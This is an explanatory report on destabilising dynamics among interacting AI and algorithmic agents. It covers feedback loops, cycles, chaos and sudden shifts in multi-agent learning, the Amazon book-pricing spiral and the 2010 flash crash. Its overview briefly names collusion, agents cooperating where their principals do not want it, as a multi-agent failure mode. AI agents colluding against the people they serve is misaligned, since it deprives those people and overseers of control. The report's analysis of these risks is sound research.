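# Destabilising Dynamics Among Interacting AI Agents

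## What the report claims, and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human direction. Many agents today are language-model agents, in which a large language model acts in a loop and observes the result of each action before choosing the next. Several agents that affect one another form a multi-agent system, and "destabilising dynamics" are the ways such a system can go wrong over time. Prices may rise or fall uncontrollably, agents may cycle through strategies without settling on one, or a market that looked calm may suddenly behave differently. This is a concern for AI safety because a developer who tests each agent alone may not foresee any of these problems.

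*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025) sets out the idea of destabilising dynamics for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems. The report distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail: miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to work together) and collusion (agents cooperate where nobody wants them to). It also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures: unequal information, network effects, pressures that select some kinds of agent over others, destabilising dynamics, difficulties with commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and security weaknesses peculiar to multi-agent systems. Section 3.4 covers destabilising dynamics in about three pages. The report has forty-four authors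 and states at the outset that authorship does not entail endorsing every claim in it, so section 3.4 cannot be taken as their agreed view, still less that of the AI companies that employ some of them.

The idea has a longer history. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), Mogul warned that large software systems would increasingly behave in ways that nobody could easily predict from their components. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), Maas applied to AI the idea that complex systems produce accidents during normal operation. Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) classifies failures among several AI systems whose designers did not intend them to conflict.

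### From equilibrium to motion

Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, usually ask which equilibrium a group of agents will reach and whether it is a good one. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Hammond and colleagues call this a "static" notion and find it too limited for agents that keep adapting. They propose to treat the group as a dynamical system, which is a set of quantities together with rules for how those quantities change over time. An equilibrium is then a fixed point, a state that the system stays in once it gets there. Even if the equilibrium is a good one, the system may never reach it, because the agents may keep circling around it.

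Which quantities change depends on whether the agents are adaptive. A non-adaptive agent has a fixed strategy, meaning a fixed rule from situations to actions, though its actions and environment vary. An adaptive agent's strategy also changes, as determined by a learning algorithm. The algorithm's learning rate sets how far the agent changes its strategy after each round of experience. For example, a shop's pricing program is non-adaptive if it always undercuts the rival by one per cent, however often its price changes. It is adaptive if it tries different discounts and keeps whichever earned most. When two adaptive agents compete, each is trying to learn about something that changes because the other is learning too.

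A language-model agent is hard to classify as adaptive or non-adaptive. Its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, usually stay fixed while it is in use, which would make it non-adaptive. But it reads a growing record of past events, and that record can change how it plays. Hammond and colleagues mention such "in-context learning" as one way behaviour can change rapidly.

### Two booksellers

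The first of the five kinds of behaviour in section 3.4 is the feedback loop, a process whose output returns as its input and either amplifies or damps a change. Two lines of arithmetic can produce a loop that grows without limit.

In April 2011 Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, the cheaper of them at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) described how he worked out both sellers' pricing rules by checking the page every day. Once a day a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin to cover buying it elsewhere if somebody placed an order.

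Suppose bordeebook asks a price *p*. After one full round it asks

1.270589 × 0.9983 × *p* ≈ 1.2684 × *p*,

and after *n* rounds 1.2684ⁿ × *p*. The price grows by about 27 per cent a day and doubles roughly every three days. The published figures fit this very well. On his second day of watching, Eisen saw the dearer copy reach $3,536,675.57; eight more rounds at these factors give the peak he reported for 18 April, $23,698,655.93, to within fifty dollars. The next day somebody evidently noticed. The price at profnath fell to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97. Left alone again, the same two rules would have needed about fifty-one days to climb back to the peak.

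Prices grow each round if the product of the two factors is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. If profnath had undercut by 25 per cent, the product would have been about 0.95, and both prices would have fallen by about five per cent a round. The product equals 1 at a discount of about 21 per cent. A price of zero is a fixed point in either case, but when the product is above 1, a small departure from zero grows instead of dying away.

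Hammond and colleagues tell this story in footnote 18, and refer back to it in section 3.4 as a simple and amusing case of a feedback loop. They describe the two programs as "repeatedly lowering and raising their prices", which is not quite right. Neither program lowered its price until the reset. Each day, profnath undercut its rival by raising its own price to slightly below the rival's.

More importantly, neither program learned. The two factors stayed the same for as long as Eisen watched, which makes these non-adaptive agents by the report's definition, so the case doesn't support any claims about agents that adapt. It does support the worry about testing agents one at a time. Against a rival price of $10.00, profnath's rule gives $9.98, and no reasonable test of that rule alone would have revealed a problem.

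### Cycles, chaos, sudden shifts and unfamiliar company

The next kind on the list is cyclic behaviour, in which a system settles into a repeating sequence of states, called a limit cycle, instead of a fixed point. The report's example is Q-learning, a method by which an agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring. A single Q-learner will find the best policy under modest conditions, but several learning together can cycle. Hammond and colleagues grant that cycles need not be dangerous in themselves, but they can do harm when someone relies on the system to reach a fixed point. In a second-price auction, for instance, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so each bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to it. Automated bidders that keep adjusting to one another may never converge on those true values, and the auction then loses the property its designers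 chose it for.

Chaos is deterministic, non-repeating behaviour in which tiny initial differences grow exponentially. If the gap between two nearly identical starting points doubles every round, an error of one part in a million grows as large as the quantity itself in about twenty rounds, after which forecasts are worthless. The Lyapunov exponent measures the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. But chaos also requires the quantities to stay within bounds, so that their path keeps returning to the same region without repeating itself. The prices in two bookselling duels that began a cent apart would separate exponentially, with an exponent of about 0.24 per round, but they would not be chaotic, because they would keep growing by a predictable 27 per cent a day. Hammond and colleagues add that chaos has a rigorous definition only for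 deterministic systems. This makes the concept harder to apply to language models, which normally generate text partly at random.

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the kind of behaviour a system shows after a small change in a parameter. Mathematicians call this a bifurcation. The booksellers are a simple example, because raising the product of their factors from 0.99 to 1.01 makes prices grow without limit instead of slowly falling. The report's triggers are the arrival of new agents, or a change in how readily learning agents explore, which means trying actions other than the one they currently favour.

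The last item is distributional shift, where an agent meets situations unlike those it trained on. Other agents can cause this by changing their behaviour. A negotiating agent that trained against too narrow a range of counterparts may be disastrously overconfident when it meets a different one. But this is more a failure to generalise than an instability, because it can happen in a single meeting with an opponent that never changes. Hammond and colleagues seem partly aware of this. They leave distributional shift out of the examples of dynamic instability in their definition, and a page or so later they list it among the possible triggers of a phase transition, where it fits better, as a cause.

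### How strong the claim is

Most of the argument in section 3.4 is about what can happen. Hammond and colleagues say that interacting agents can produce dynamics that are hard to predict or control, and that these sometimes have damaging runaway effects. They note that a single non-adaptive agent may also get stuck in a loop, and they claim only that the presence of several adaptive agents gives "greater opportunity for instabilities to arise". They describe effects unique to multiple agents only once, when they write that multi-agent learning can lead to a variety of phenomena that do not occur in single-agent learning.

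The claim is that more agents and more adaptation mean more ways for things to become unstable. Because the section contains no estimate of how often this will happen or how much damage it would do, a handful of examples would establish the claim. It is much harder to settle whether the behaviour is likely in systems that people actually build, which is what a regulator or a bank would want to know.

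According to the report, most theoretical and empirical work on destabilising dynamics so far concerned small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms. One of the few exceptions joined two large models in a loop, GPT-4 with vision and the image generator DALL-E 3, and found that their outputs could be stable or unstable depending on the first input. Hammond and colleagues knew of no instance of chaos in the frontier AI systems of February 2025. Only two of the report's thirteen case studies are labelled as destabilising dynamics. One is an experiment in which language models played nations in simulated military crises, and the other is the flash crash of 6 May 2010 (a flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in market prices that largely reverses within minutes). *New Report* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the publication, conceded of multi-agent risks as a whole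 that most of these dynamics "have not yet emerged".

### Three sources of instability

The examples in section 3.4 have different causes, and the differences matter because what cures one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes the agents learn from each other. Each changes its strategy because the others have changed theirs, and the strategies cycle or change chaotically. Learning causes this instability, so freezing the strategies would end it, and lowering the learning rate might.

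The booksellers' case shows that fixed rules reacting to each other can do as much damage as rules that learn. Their pricing rules did not learn, so freezing learning would not have stopped the price spiral. A price ceiling would have stopped it, as would a person checking the page once a week.

In a common response, many agents act alike because they receive the same signal or share a model, without reacting to each other. If ten thousand trading agents run on one language model and all read the same alarming headline, they may all sell within the same second. Keeping them from observing one another would not prevent this, but running them on different models might. In their section on dynamics, Hammond and colleagues mention this mechanism only in a footnote to the flash crash, where they add that it could become much worse if a few frontier models make the decisions for a vast number of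 agents. They discuss shared models at more length under network effects, a different risk factor.

An experimenter can separate the three mechanisms in a laboratory by first freezing the agents' strategies to see whether the instability persists, then replacing each agent's live rivals with a recording of their past behaviour. If the agents still all move suddenly in the same direction at the same moment, they are responding to something they have in common. Real markets seldom allow such experiments, and the mechanisms also mix there. When thousands of agents sell on the same news, the price drops, and agents react to the drop as a further signal, which turns a common response into a feedback loop.

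The distinction already affects how people use the term. In August 2026, eighteen months after the Cooperative AI Foundation's report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) used "destabilising dynamics" with a different emphasis. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote it for the Australian government. It defines destabilising dynamics as a failure mode in which many agents, each operating independently, do the same thing at once and so disrupt the market or other environment they share. It attributes this to a risk factor it calls "correlated decision-making at scale". It treats feedback loops as a secondary effect that may follow once the environment responds.

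Their main example is a market for insurance or household energy in which AI agents shop on behalf of consumers. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price to cope with the surge. The agents then switch to the next-cheapest supplier, which raises its price in turn, and the cycle repeats. This doesn't require anyone to learn. The buyers always take the cheapest offer and the sellers always charge more when demand jumps, so common response starts the cycle and fixed rules keep it going. In their glossary, Reid and colleagues shorten the definition further, to the synchronised surge alone. Their framework treats adaptation as a separate risk factor. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), which commissioned the work, says in a summary of the same title that none of the failure modes is entirely new, but that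 agents make them faster and larger and leave people fewer chances to intervene.

The Australian definition is useful because it does not depend on agents that learn while in use, and it describes something a marketplace operator could watch for. Both groups also propose forced pauses, modelled on the stock market's circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far or too fast. But the two definitions require different evidence. If every shopping agent in a country changed its electricity supplier on the same morning, that would be destabilising dynamics as Reid and colleagues define them, but it would not be evidence that agents which learn from one another fall into cycles or chaos.

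## Theory: cycles, chaos and sudden shifts among learning agents

Booksellers that set their prices as multiples of each other's can wreck a market without learning anything. Section 3.4 of the Cooperative AI Foundation's report also claims that agents that learn by adapting to one another may never settle into stable behaviour. Most of the support for this claim comes from mathematical proofs about simple learning rules in small games.

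### One learner and several

Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only for a lone agent. Such an agent needs only its reward estimates, called Q-values, because it can take the action with the highest one. In 2005 Zinkevich and co-authors proved that several agents may need more. According to the restatement of their theorem in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two games can have identical Q-values but different equilibria, even with only two states and two agents who take turns.

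The problem arises when two actions have exactly the same value to an agent. Its Q-values then don't show how often to take each one, but the equilibrium may depend on that frequency, because it determines what the other agent will do. In these games, value iteration, the exact calculation that Q-learning approximates by trial and error, ends up repeating a finite cycle of policies. The theorem covers only this calculation, which requires knowing the rules of the game. It shows that the guarantee for one agent doesn't extend to several, but not how often real Q-learners cycle.

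### Two roads

A simpler game can produce a fixed point, a cycle or chaos, with abrupt changes between them. Every morning a large population of drivers chooses between two roads, and each road gets slower in proportion to its traffic. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a standard rule in machine learning. After each trip, a driver multiplies the probability of choosing each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's travel time, where ε is the learning rate, then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1.

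Let *x* be the share of drivers on road one and *b* its share at equilibrium, where both roads cost the same. The next day's share is

*x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) · exp(*a*(*x* − *b*))),

where *a* = *N* · ln(1/(1 − ε)) and *N* is the total traffic, in units that make the two roads' cost coefficients add up to 1. The rule is easier to follow in terms of the log-odds of taking road one, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which fall each day by *a*(*x* − *b*). If road one has too many drivers, its odds fall in proportion to the excess, and *a* sets how sharply.

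Close to equilibrium, each day multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *ab*(1 − *b*). The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires *a* to be below 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)). For two identical roads, *b* is 0.5 and the threshold is 8. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers start on road one. With *a* = 4, the share is 50.1 per cent the next day and practically 50 from then on. With *a* = 10, it goes 60, 36, 70, 24, 81, 16, 85, and ends up alternating between about 14.5 and 85.5 per cent. So many drivers leave the crowded road each day that they crowd the other one. Chotibut and colleagues proved that up to 8 every starting point (other than everyone on one road) leads to the even split, and that above 8 almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle, a change known as a bifurcation.

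Unequal roads can produce chaos. With *b* = 0.7, the threshold is about 9.5. As *a* rises past it, simulations show a two-day cycle, then a four-day cycle, then chaos. Chotibut and colleagues proved that for any *b* other than 0.5, a large enough *a* produces an orbit that repeats every three days. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, such an orbit implies an uncountable set of starting points, any two of which lead to paths that come arbitrarily close together and move apart again, infinitely often. This set can be so small that a randomly chosen starting point would almost never be in it, so the theorem does not show that typical paths are chaotic. For some large values of *a*, typical paths settle into a regular cycle.

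Since *a* is proportional to *N*, extra traffic alone can push it past the threshold. In a town with identical roads and *a* = 5, traffic settles. If traffic doubles, *a* becomes 10 and the two-day cycle appears, even though drivers learn no faster than before. A smaller learning rate raises the limit on traffic but doesn't remove it. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 796 units.

This depends on drivers reacting to the absolute difference in travel time, which grows with traffic. If they reacted to the percentage difference, *a* would stay the same regardless of the number of drivers. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) defends the assumption by arguing that people respond more sharply as delays grow, and extends the chaos result to a much wider family of learning rules. With one rule in that family and *b* = 0.61, the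 equilibrium is stable against small disturbances but other starting points lead to chaos, so an engineer who tested only small disturbances would wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

The instability may not be peculiar to groups. In this game the drivers' interests are so well aligned that the equilibrium also minimises total travel cost. A single planner who controlled *x* and used the same formula to reduce that total would overshoot in the same way, as any optimiser does when its steps are too large. Training a single learner can be unstable for the same reason. In the crowd, however, nobody chose the step size. Each driver's rule is harmless on its own, and a driver tested alone on roads with fixed costs would move steadily to the lower-cost road.

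The example also combines two of the three possible mechanisms. The drivers are learning, since their strategies change, and freezing those strategies would end the cycle. But they also all respond to the same signal, yesterday's travel times, and move together. Making the drivers more varied does not always prevent chaos, since fast and slow learners still move in the same direction on the same day. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) gave drivers different learning rates and initial beliefs. The population converges if everyone learns slowly enough, but becomes chaotic if everyone learns fast enough and the roads differ. Chaos appeared in a simulation with 999 types of driver whose individual values of *a* ranged from 6 to 42.

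### Whether it matters that play never settles

Even when the traffic is chaotic, its long-run average equals the equilibrium. The log-odds fall by *a*(*x* − *b*) each day, so their total change is −*a* times the sum of the daily errors, *x* − *b*. Because the log-odds stay within bounds, that sum does too, so the average error approaches zero as the number of days grows.

In the two-day cycle with *a* = 10, each road's average traffic and travel time are the same as at equilibrium, but the average driver's trip takes about 50 per cent longer because 85.5 per cent of drivers are on the crowded road each day. As total traffic grows, this increase approaches 100 per cent, the worst possible outcome in this game. If traffic stays constant, a learning rate that shrinks over time eventually removes the problem. However, Chotibut and colleagues point out that the chaotic period before then can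 be arbitrarily long, and that it may never end if traffic keeps growing.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game*, studied two players who learn a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors by adjusting how often they play each move. When the game is zero-sum, so that one player's gain is always the other's loss, the learning can be chaotic, depending on the starting point. Bielawski and colleagues (2025) note that players in this zero-sum case still earn on average what they would at equilibrium. These researchers consider chaos more worrying among agents with aligned interests, because there it means persistent miscoordination and waste.

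### How common chaos is

A few examples can't establish that chaos is typical, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated games at random. Two players each had 50 moves, with payoffs drawn from a normal distribution. The players favoured moves that would have done well in the past. Three numbers mattered most: how quickly the players forgot old results, how strongly they favoured a move with a small advantage, and how far one player's gain tended to be the other's loss.

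The players converged when they forgot quickly and their interests were nearly opposed, but usually fell into limit cycles or chaos when they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated. Galla and Farmer identified the chaos by computing Lyapunov exponents. Payoffs in the chaotic games had calm stretches broken by bursts of large changes, much as financial markets do. Estimates from experiments with people suggested that human learners may be in or near the chaotic region, although most of those experiments used much smaller games.

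Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to more players and calculated where a unique fixed point becomes unstable when the number of moves is very large. If the players' payoffs are unrelated, the ratio of forgetting to responsiveness must exceed √(e(*p* − 1)) for *p* players to converge. This threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. In competitive games, the unstable region grows roughly with the square root of the number of players, and Sanders and colleagues concluded that complex behaviour is the norm in games with many players. Hammond and colleagues cite this work for their claim that chaos can become the norm as agents are added.

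The evidence for chaos itself is limited. The calculation shows where convergence fails but not what replaces it. The simulations had at most five players, because the payoff tables soon become too large for a computer's memory, and the five-player games allowed only four moves per player. Runs counted as chaotic if they had neither settled nor begun to repeat after 500,000 steps. Sanders and colleagues report that they also computed Lyapunov exponents and mostly found chaos, but they did not publish those results. When players' interests were aligned and there was no single fixed point, there were usually several.

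A more basic objection is that random games may not resemble real ones. In a random game, each combination of moves has its own unrelated payoff, whereas a driver cares only about how many others are on the road and a trader mostly cares about the price. Galla and Farmer reply that any real game is a possible draw from their random ones, so its competitiveness and the players' memory should predict how it behaves. But a real game may be an unusual draw, and the two-road game is a very unusual one because its payoffs are highly regular.

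The number of agents matters less under other assumptions about structure. Hussain, Piliouras and co-authors studied Q-learning on networks in which each agent plays only against its neighbours. They found conditions for convergence that depend on the network and the strength of the interactions. These conditions need not become harder to meet as more agents join.

In *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game*, Chan and Galla (2026) found that a larger share of learners can make learning more stable. In one version of their model, "producers" always take part, while "speculators" learn whether taking part is worth the cost. Starting from a population of mostly producers, increasing the share of speculators first made learning unstable. For some costs, increasing it further made learning stable again. Chan and Galla suggest that this happens because speculators take part less often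 when they have fewer producers to profit from. Simulations with 100 players supported this. More adaptive agents may well create more opportunities for instability, as Hammond and colleagues put it, but in this model instability doesn't always increase with the share of learners.

### Exploration and abrupt change

A group of learners can also suddenly change its behaviour when each agent's settings change only slightly. Hammond and colleagues cite Leonardos and Piliouras (2022), who showed that changing how much Q-learners explore can alter the number and stability of a game's equilibria, with potentially unlimited effects on the agents' rewards.

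A game with two hunters shows how this can happen. Hunting hare earns 3 for certain. Hunting stag earns 4 if the other hunter does the same and nothing otherwise. Suppose each hunter's odds of choosing stag are exp(*d*/*T*), where *d* is the expected advantage of stag over hare and *T* measures exploration. At *T* = 0.27 the hunters can settle at choosing stag about 95 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of about 3.8. At *T* = 0.29 this fixed point no longer exists. Each hunter's experiments make stag less attractive to the other, who then chooses it less, until both almost always hunt hare, for a payoff of 3. Returning *T* to 0.27 does not restore stag hunting, because hunting hare is also stable at that level. If one hunter's habits were fixed, the other's choices would shift only slightly when *T* rose and would shift back when *T* fell.

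Paes Leme and co-authors (2024) modelled programs that bid for online advertising space on an advertiser's behalf and adjust their bids to meet a target return on spending. In the model, these programs may cycle, or end up in different states depending on where they began. Hammond and colleagues draw on this research for their example of a second-price auction whose bidders never settle on their true values. Of the theoretical examples in section 3.4, it is the closest to existing business, since advertisers do use such programs, but the result comes from a model, not from losses recorded in an actual auction.

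### Noise, delay and real algorithms

Most of these models are deterministic, whereas real learners explore at random and see noisy results. Sanders and colleagues expected noise to make complex behaviour more common. In *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) show that learning generally does not converge under persistent noise. In strongly monotone games, where incentives pull the players back towards a single equilibrium, play still always returns close to that equilibrium and spends most of its time there, but it can fail to do so in other games.

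The models also leave out much of what practical systems contain. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the usual equations describe idealised, infinite populations and omit neural networks and the replay of stored experience, among other things. They also do not capture the randomness of learning in small groups. Instability does occur when real systems train together, but these equations cannot predict when it will.

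Learning can also make a group more stable. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 240 agents that gained from radical behaviour but faced punishment from an institution that relied on an out-of-date alarm signal. Agents with a fixed policy never ran out of control. Agents that followed a simple threshold rule, misbehaving whenever the alarm was low, were perfectly stable without delay but ran out of control 96 per cent of the time once the delay exceeded 8 steps. Q-learners did so less often, 66 per cent of the time at a delay of 20, because their value estimates retained some memory of past punishment. This is a single simulation of a stylised situation, but unlike the two-road game it separates reacting from learning, and reacting caused more instability.

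### Ways to stabilise learning

The simplest remedies are smaller learning steps and more forgetting. Forgetting works much like exploration in these models, pulling each player back towards choosing at random. This restores convergence in random games, but the fixed point is generally not an equilibrium of the original game, so the players give up some reward for predictability. In the stag hunt, more exploration also leaves only one stable outcome, the worse one. Chan and Galla found that built-in preferences for one action also stabilise learning, because a player with a strong habit reacts less to the others.

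Hammond and colleagues mention a more mathematical approach, from Nagarajan and co-authors (2020) and Piliouras and Wang (2021), which is to arrange the learning so that some quantity never changes. Such a "conservation law" or "constant of motion" confines the system to a smaller set of states and makes it easier to predict. The zero-sum game of rock-paper-scissors already has one, since a certain measure of the players' distance from equilibrium stays constant. The mixed population of drivers has many. If each type's log-odds is divided by its own *a*, the difference between any two types stays constant, because every type's figure falls by the same amount each day. These constants allowed Bielawski and colleagues to reduce 999 interacting types to an equation in one variable. Yet both systems can be chaotic, so although a conserved quantity may make a system easier to analyse and rule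 out some behaviour, it doesn't by itself make the agents settle.

Agents can also take each other's learning into account. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a method in which one learner looks several steps ahead through the updates the others will make. In various small games, the agents converged when the learner looked far enough ahead, even on an equilibrium that ordinary learning would have moved away from. The method requires simulating how the other agents learn, which is feasible when one developer trains them all but much harder when they belong to competing firms.

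## Case evidence: the 2010 flash crash and automated markets

Competing firms have run trading programs against one another for decades, usually unable to inspect or simulate each other's code. Financial markets therefore offer the longest real record of how automated agents behave together. Hammond and colleagues take their main historical example from that record, writing that the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes on 6 May 2010. They don't mention that most prices had recovered by shortly after 3 p.m. that day. They also don't discuss whether the programs were learning, which matters more for their claim about adaptive agents.

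### From 2:32 to 3:08

The main official account of the crash is a joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report at length and adds its own analysis of the trading data.

Worries about European government debt had already unsettled the market that day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, and investors often sell it to protect against a fall in shares they own. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This is a reasonable way to hide a large order if high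 volume means many willing buyers, but it works badly if the same contracts are changing hands repeatedly.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and rarely hold much for long. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis while selling the matching shares, or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon began trading contracts back and forth with one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the staff's figures for the worst moments. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, these traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The index fell another 1.7 per cent in those seconds. Orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

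At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had set it to act when a chain of orders would otherwise move the price more than six index points because there were too few orders on the other side. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the reopening price. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and began to rise shortly afterwards. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop.

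Individual shares fared worse. According to the staff report, many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sudden price move, so a large number of potential buyers withdrew at about the same time. Stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level, kept arriving. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the securities' 2:40 prices. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

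### How the selling fed on itself

When the staff published their findings, CNNMoney (2010) reported that the selling program responded to rising volume by feeding more orders into the market. How strongly this feedback increases sales depends on how often each contract is resold. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the first sale. Each contract sold then adds *m* to that minute's volume, so the program sells 0.09 × *m* extra contracts in the next minute. Sales grow without limit if *m* is above about 11. If *m* is 5, they level off at about 1.8 times what everyone else's trading alone would have produced.

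However, the loop between selling and volume cannot fully explain the crash, because the program sold faster after buyers returned and prices still rose. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51, at around 7,000 a minute.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the attention on this one order, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. The second figure is weak evidence that the order was harmless, since the program was designed to stay near 9 per cent whatever its effect on the market. It is more useful to compare the order with what middlemen were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held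 more than 6,000 contracts over the four days they studied. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Other traders had to buy the difference, and they demanded a much lower price.

### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko and colleagues had data on every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders from their behaviour on the first three days, when these accounts made about a third of all trades by volume. They compared changes in these traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the calmer days.

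Slides for an earlier version of the study, also called *The Flash Crash*, state that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash". The published article, however, says that its main comparison supports no causal inference, because prices and holdings affect each other. It also reports that these traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell significantly further. Slower market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause. High-frequency traders probably did not start the crash, but their selling worsened the fall shortly before the pause.

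Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) put more weight on the fragmentation of trading across markets. They argue that the arbitrage linking the E-mini to SPY may have broken down, cutting off sellers in one market from buyers in the other. They also found that about half of the big seller's orders were market orders, which execute at whatever price is available. This contradicts a claim by Nanex, a market data company, that the seller never submitted orders for immediate execution.

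In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader working from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC alleged that his fake sell orders had made up at least a fifth of all sell orders in the E-mini on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. But he had switched off his spoofing program about five minutes before the price reached its low, and he had used the same methods on many days when the market did not crash. He may have made the market more fragile without triggering its fall.

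These explanations are compatible. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and described how arbitrageurs spread the disruption from one market to others within minutes. His view is reasonable, but a crash with several causes is hard to use as a test of any single theory, because it happened once and nobody can rerun it without the mutual fund's program or without Sarao.

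### Thousands of smaller spikes

Events smaller than the flash crash are common. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson and co-authors (2013) searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for very fast jumps and drops. They counted an event if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day. For comparison, they note that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to see that the king is in trouble.

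Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each program uses whichever of a small set of strategies has done best lately, so when programs outnumber strategies, many end up making the same trade at once. This would be evidence for Hammond and colleagues' concern, since the programs adapt to a market of other programs. It would also be an example of common response, because they all respond to the same prices in the same way.

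But the data contain prices, not the identity of traders, so they cannot show whether a spike came from a hundred programs or from one. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) examined similar events and traced about two-thirds of them to a type of order that takes the best offers on several exchanges at once. One large order like this can move the price of a thinly traded share ten times in a fraction of a second, without any other agent reacting. Although the spikes are good evidence that prices now move faster than people can respond, they are poor evidence that interaction between programs is the reason.

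### Programs that mostly followed fixed rules

The public evidence on the crash can be explained without assuming that any program was learning. The selling program kept its 9 per cent target throughout, and both the stop-loss orders and the systems that withdrew from trading had fixed triggers. The high-frequency traders' pattern did not change, which is consistent with programs that keep the same strategy. The slower market makers' pattern did change, but a fixed rule with a threshold could produce the same statistics. Trading records do not reveal a firm's code, so they cannot rule out learning. The crash looks like a much larger version of the Amazon booksellers' price spiral, combined with firms' systems all withdrawing after the same price fall.

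The flash crash is weak evidence that agents which learn from each other become unstable. If every strategy had been fixed at 2:31, the crash would probably have unfolded in much the same way. People at trading firms revise their strategies in response to rivals over days or months, but the decline from 2:41 to the trading pause took less than five minutes.

The crash suggests that testing trading programs individually can miss failures that arise when they interact. On a calm day, a program selling 9 per cent of trading volume attracts little notice, and a system that stops trading when prices look wrong is a sensible precaution. On 6 May, one program interacted with thousands of others in a volatile market. According to the staff report, the same fund company had carried out an earlier sale of similar size by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as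 well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

Markets also crashed long before computers traded in them. On 28 May 1962 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 5.7 per cent, then recovered within three days. On 19 October 1987 it fell 22.6 per cent. Part of the selling in 1987 came from portfolio insurance, a strategy that required investors to sell index futures as prices fell. Those sales lowered prices further, which required more sales. Computers calculated how much to sell, but people did most of the trading. The feedback loop was arguably simpler than the one in 2010, because falling prices directly triggered more selling.

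So automation was not necessary for this kind of instability, but it increased the speed. In 1987 brokers and officials had hours to telephone one another, though they could not stop the fall. In 2010 the most intense part of the crash lasted about 15 seconds, and only another automatic system could have intervened in time. Hammond and colleagues write that competition pushes firms to use agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them.

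### Supervisors' warnings about AI traders

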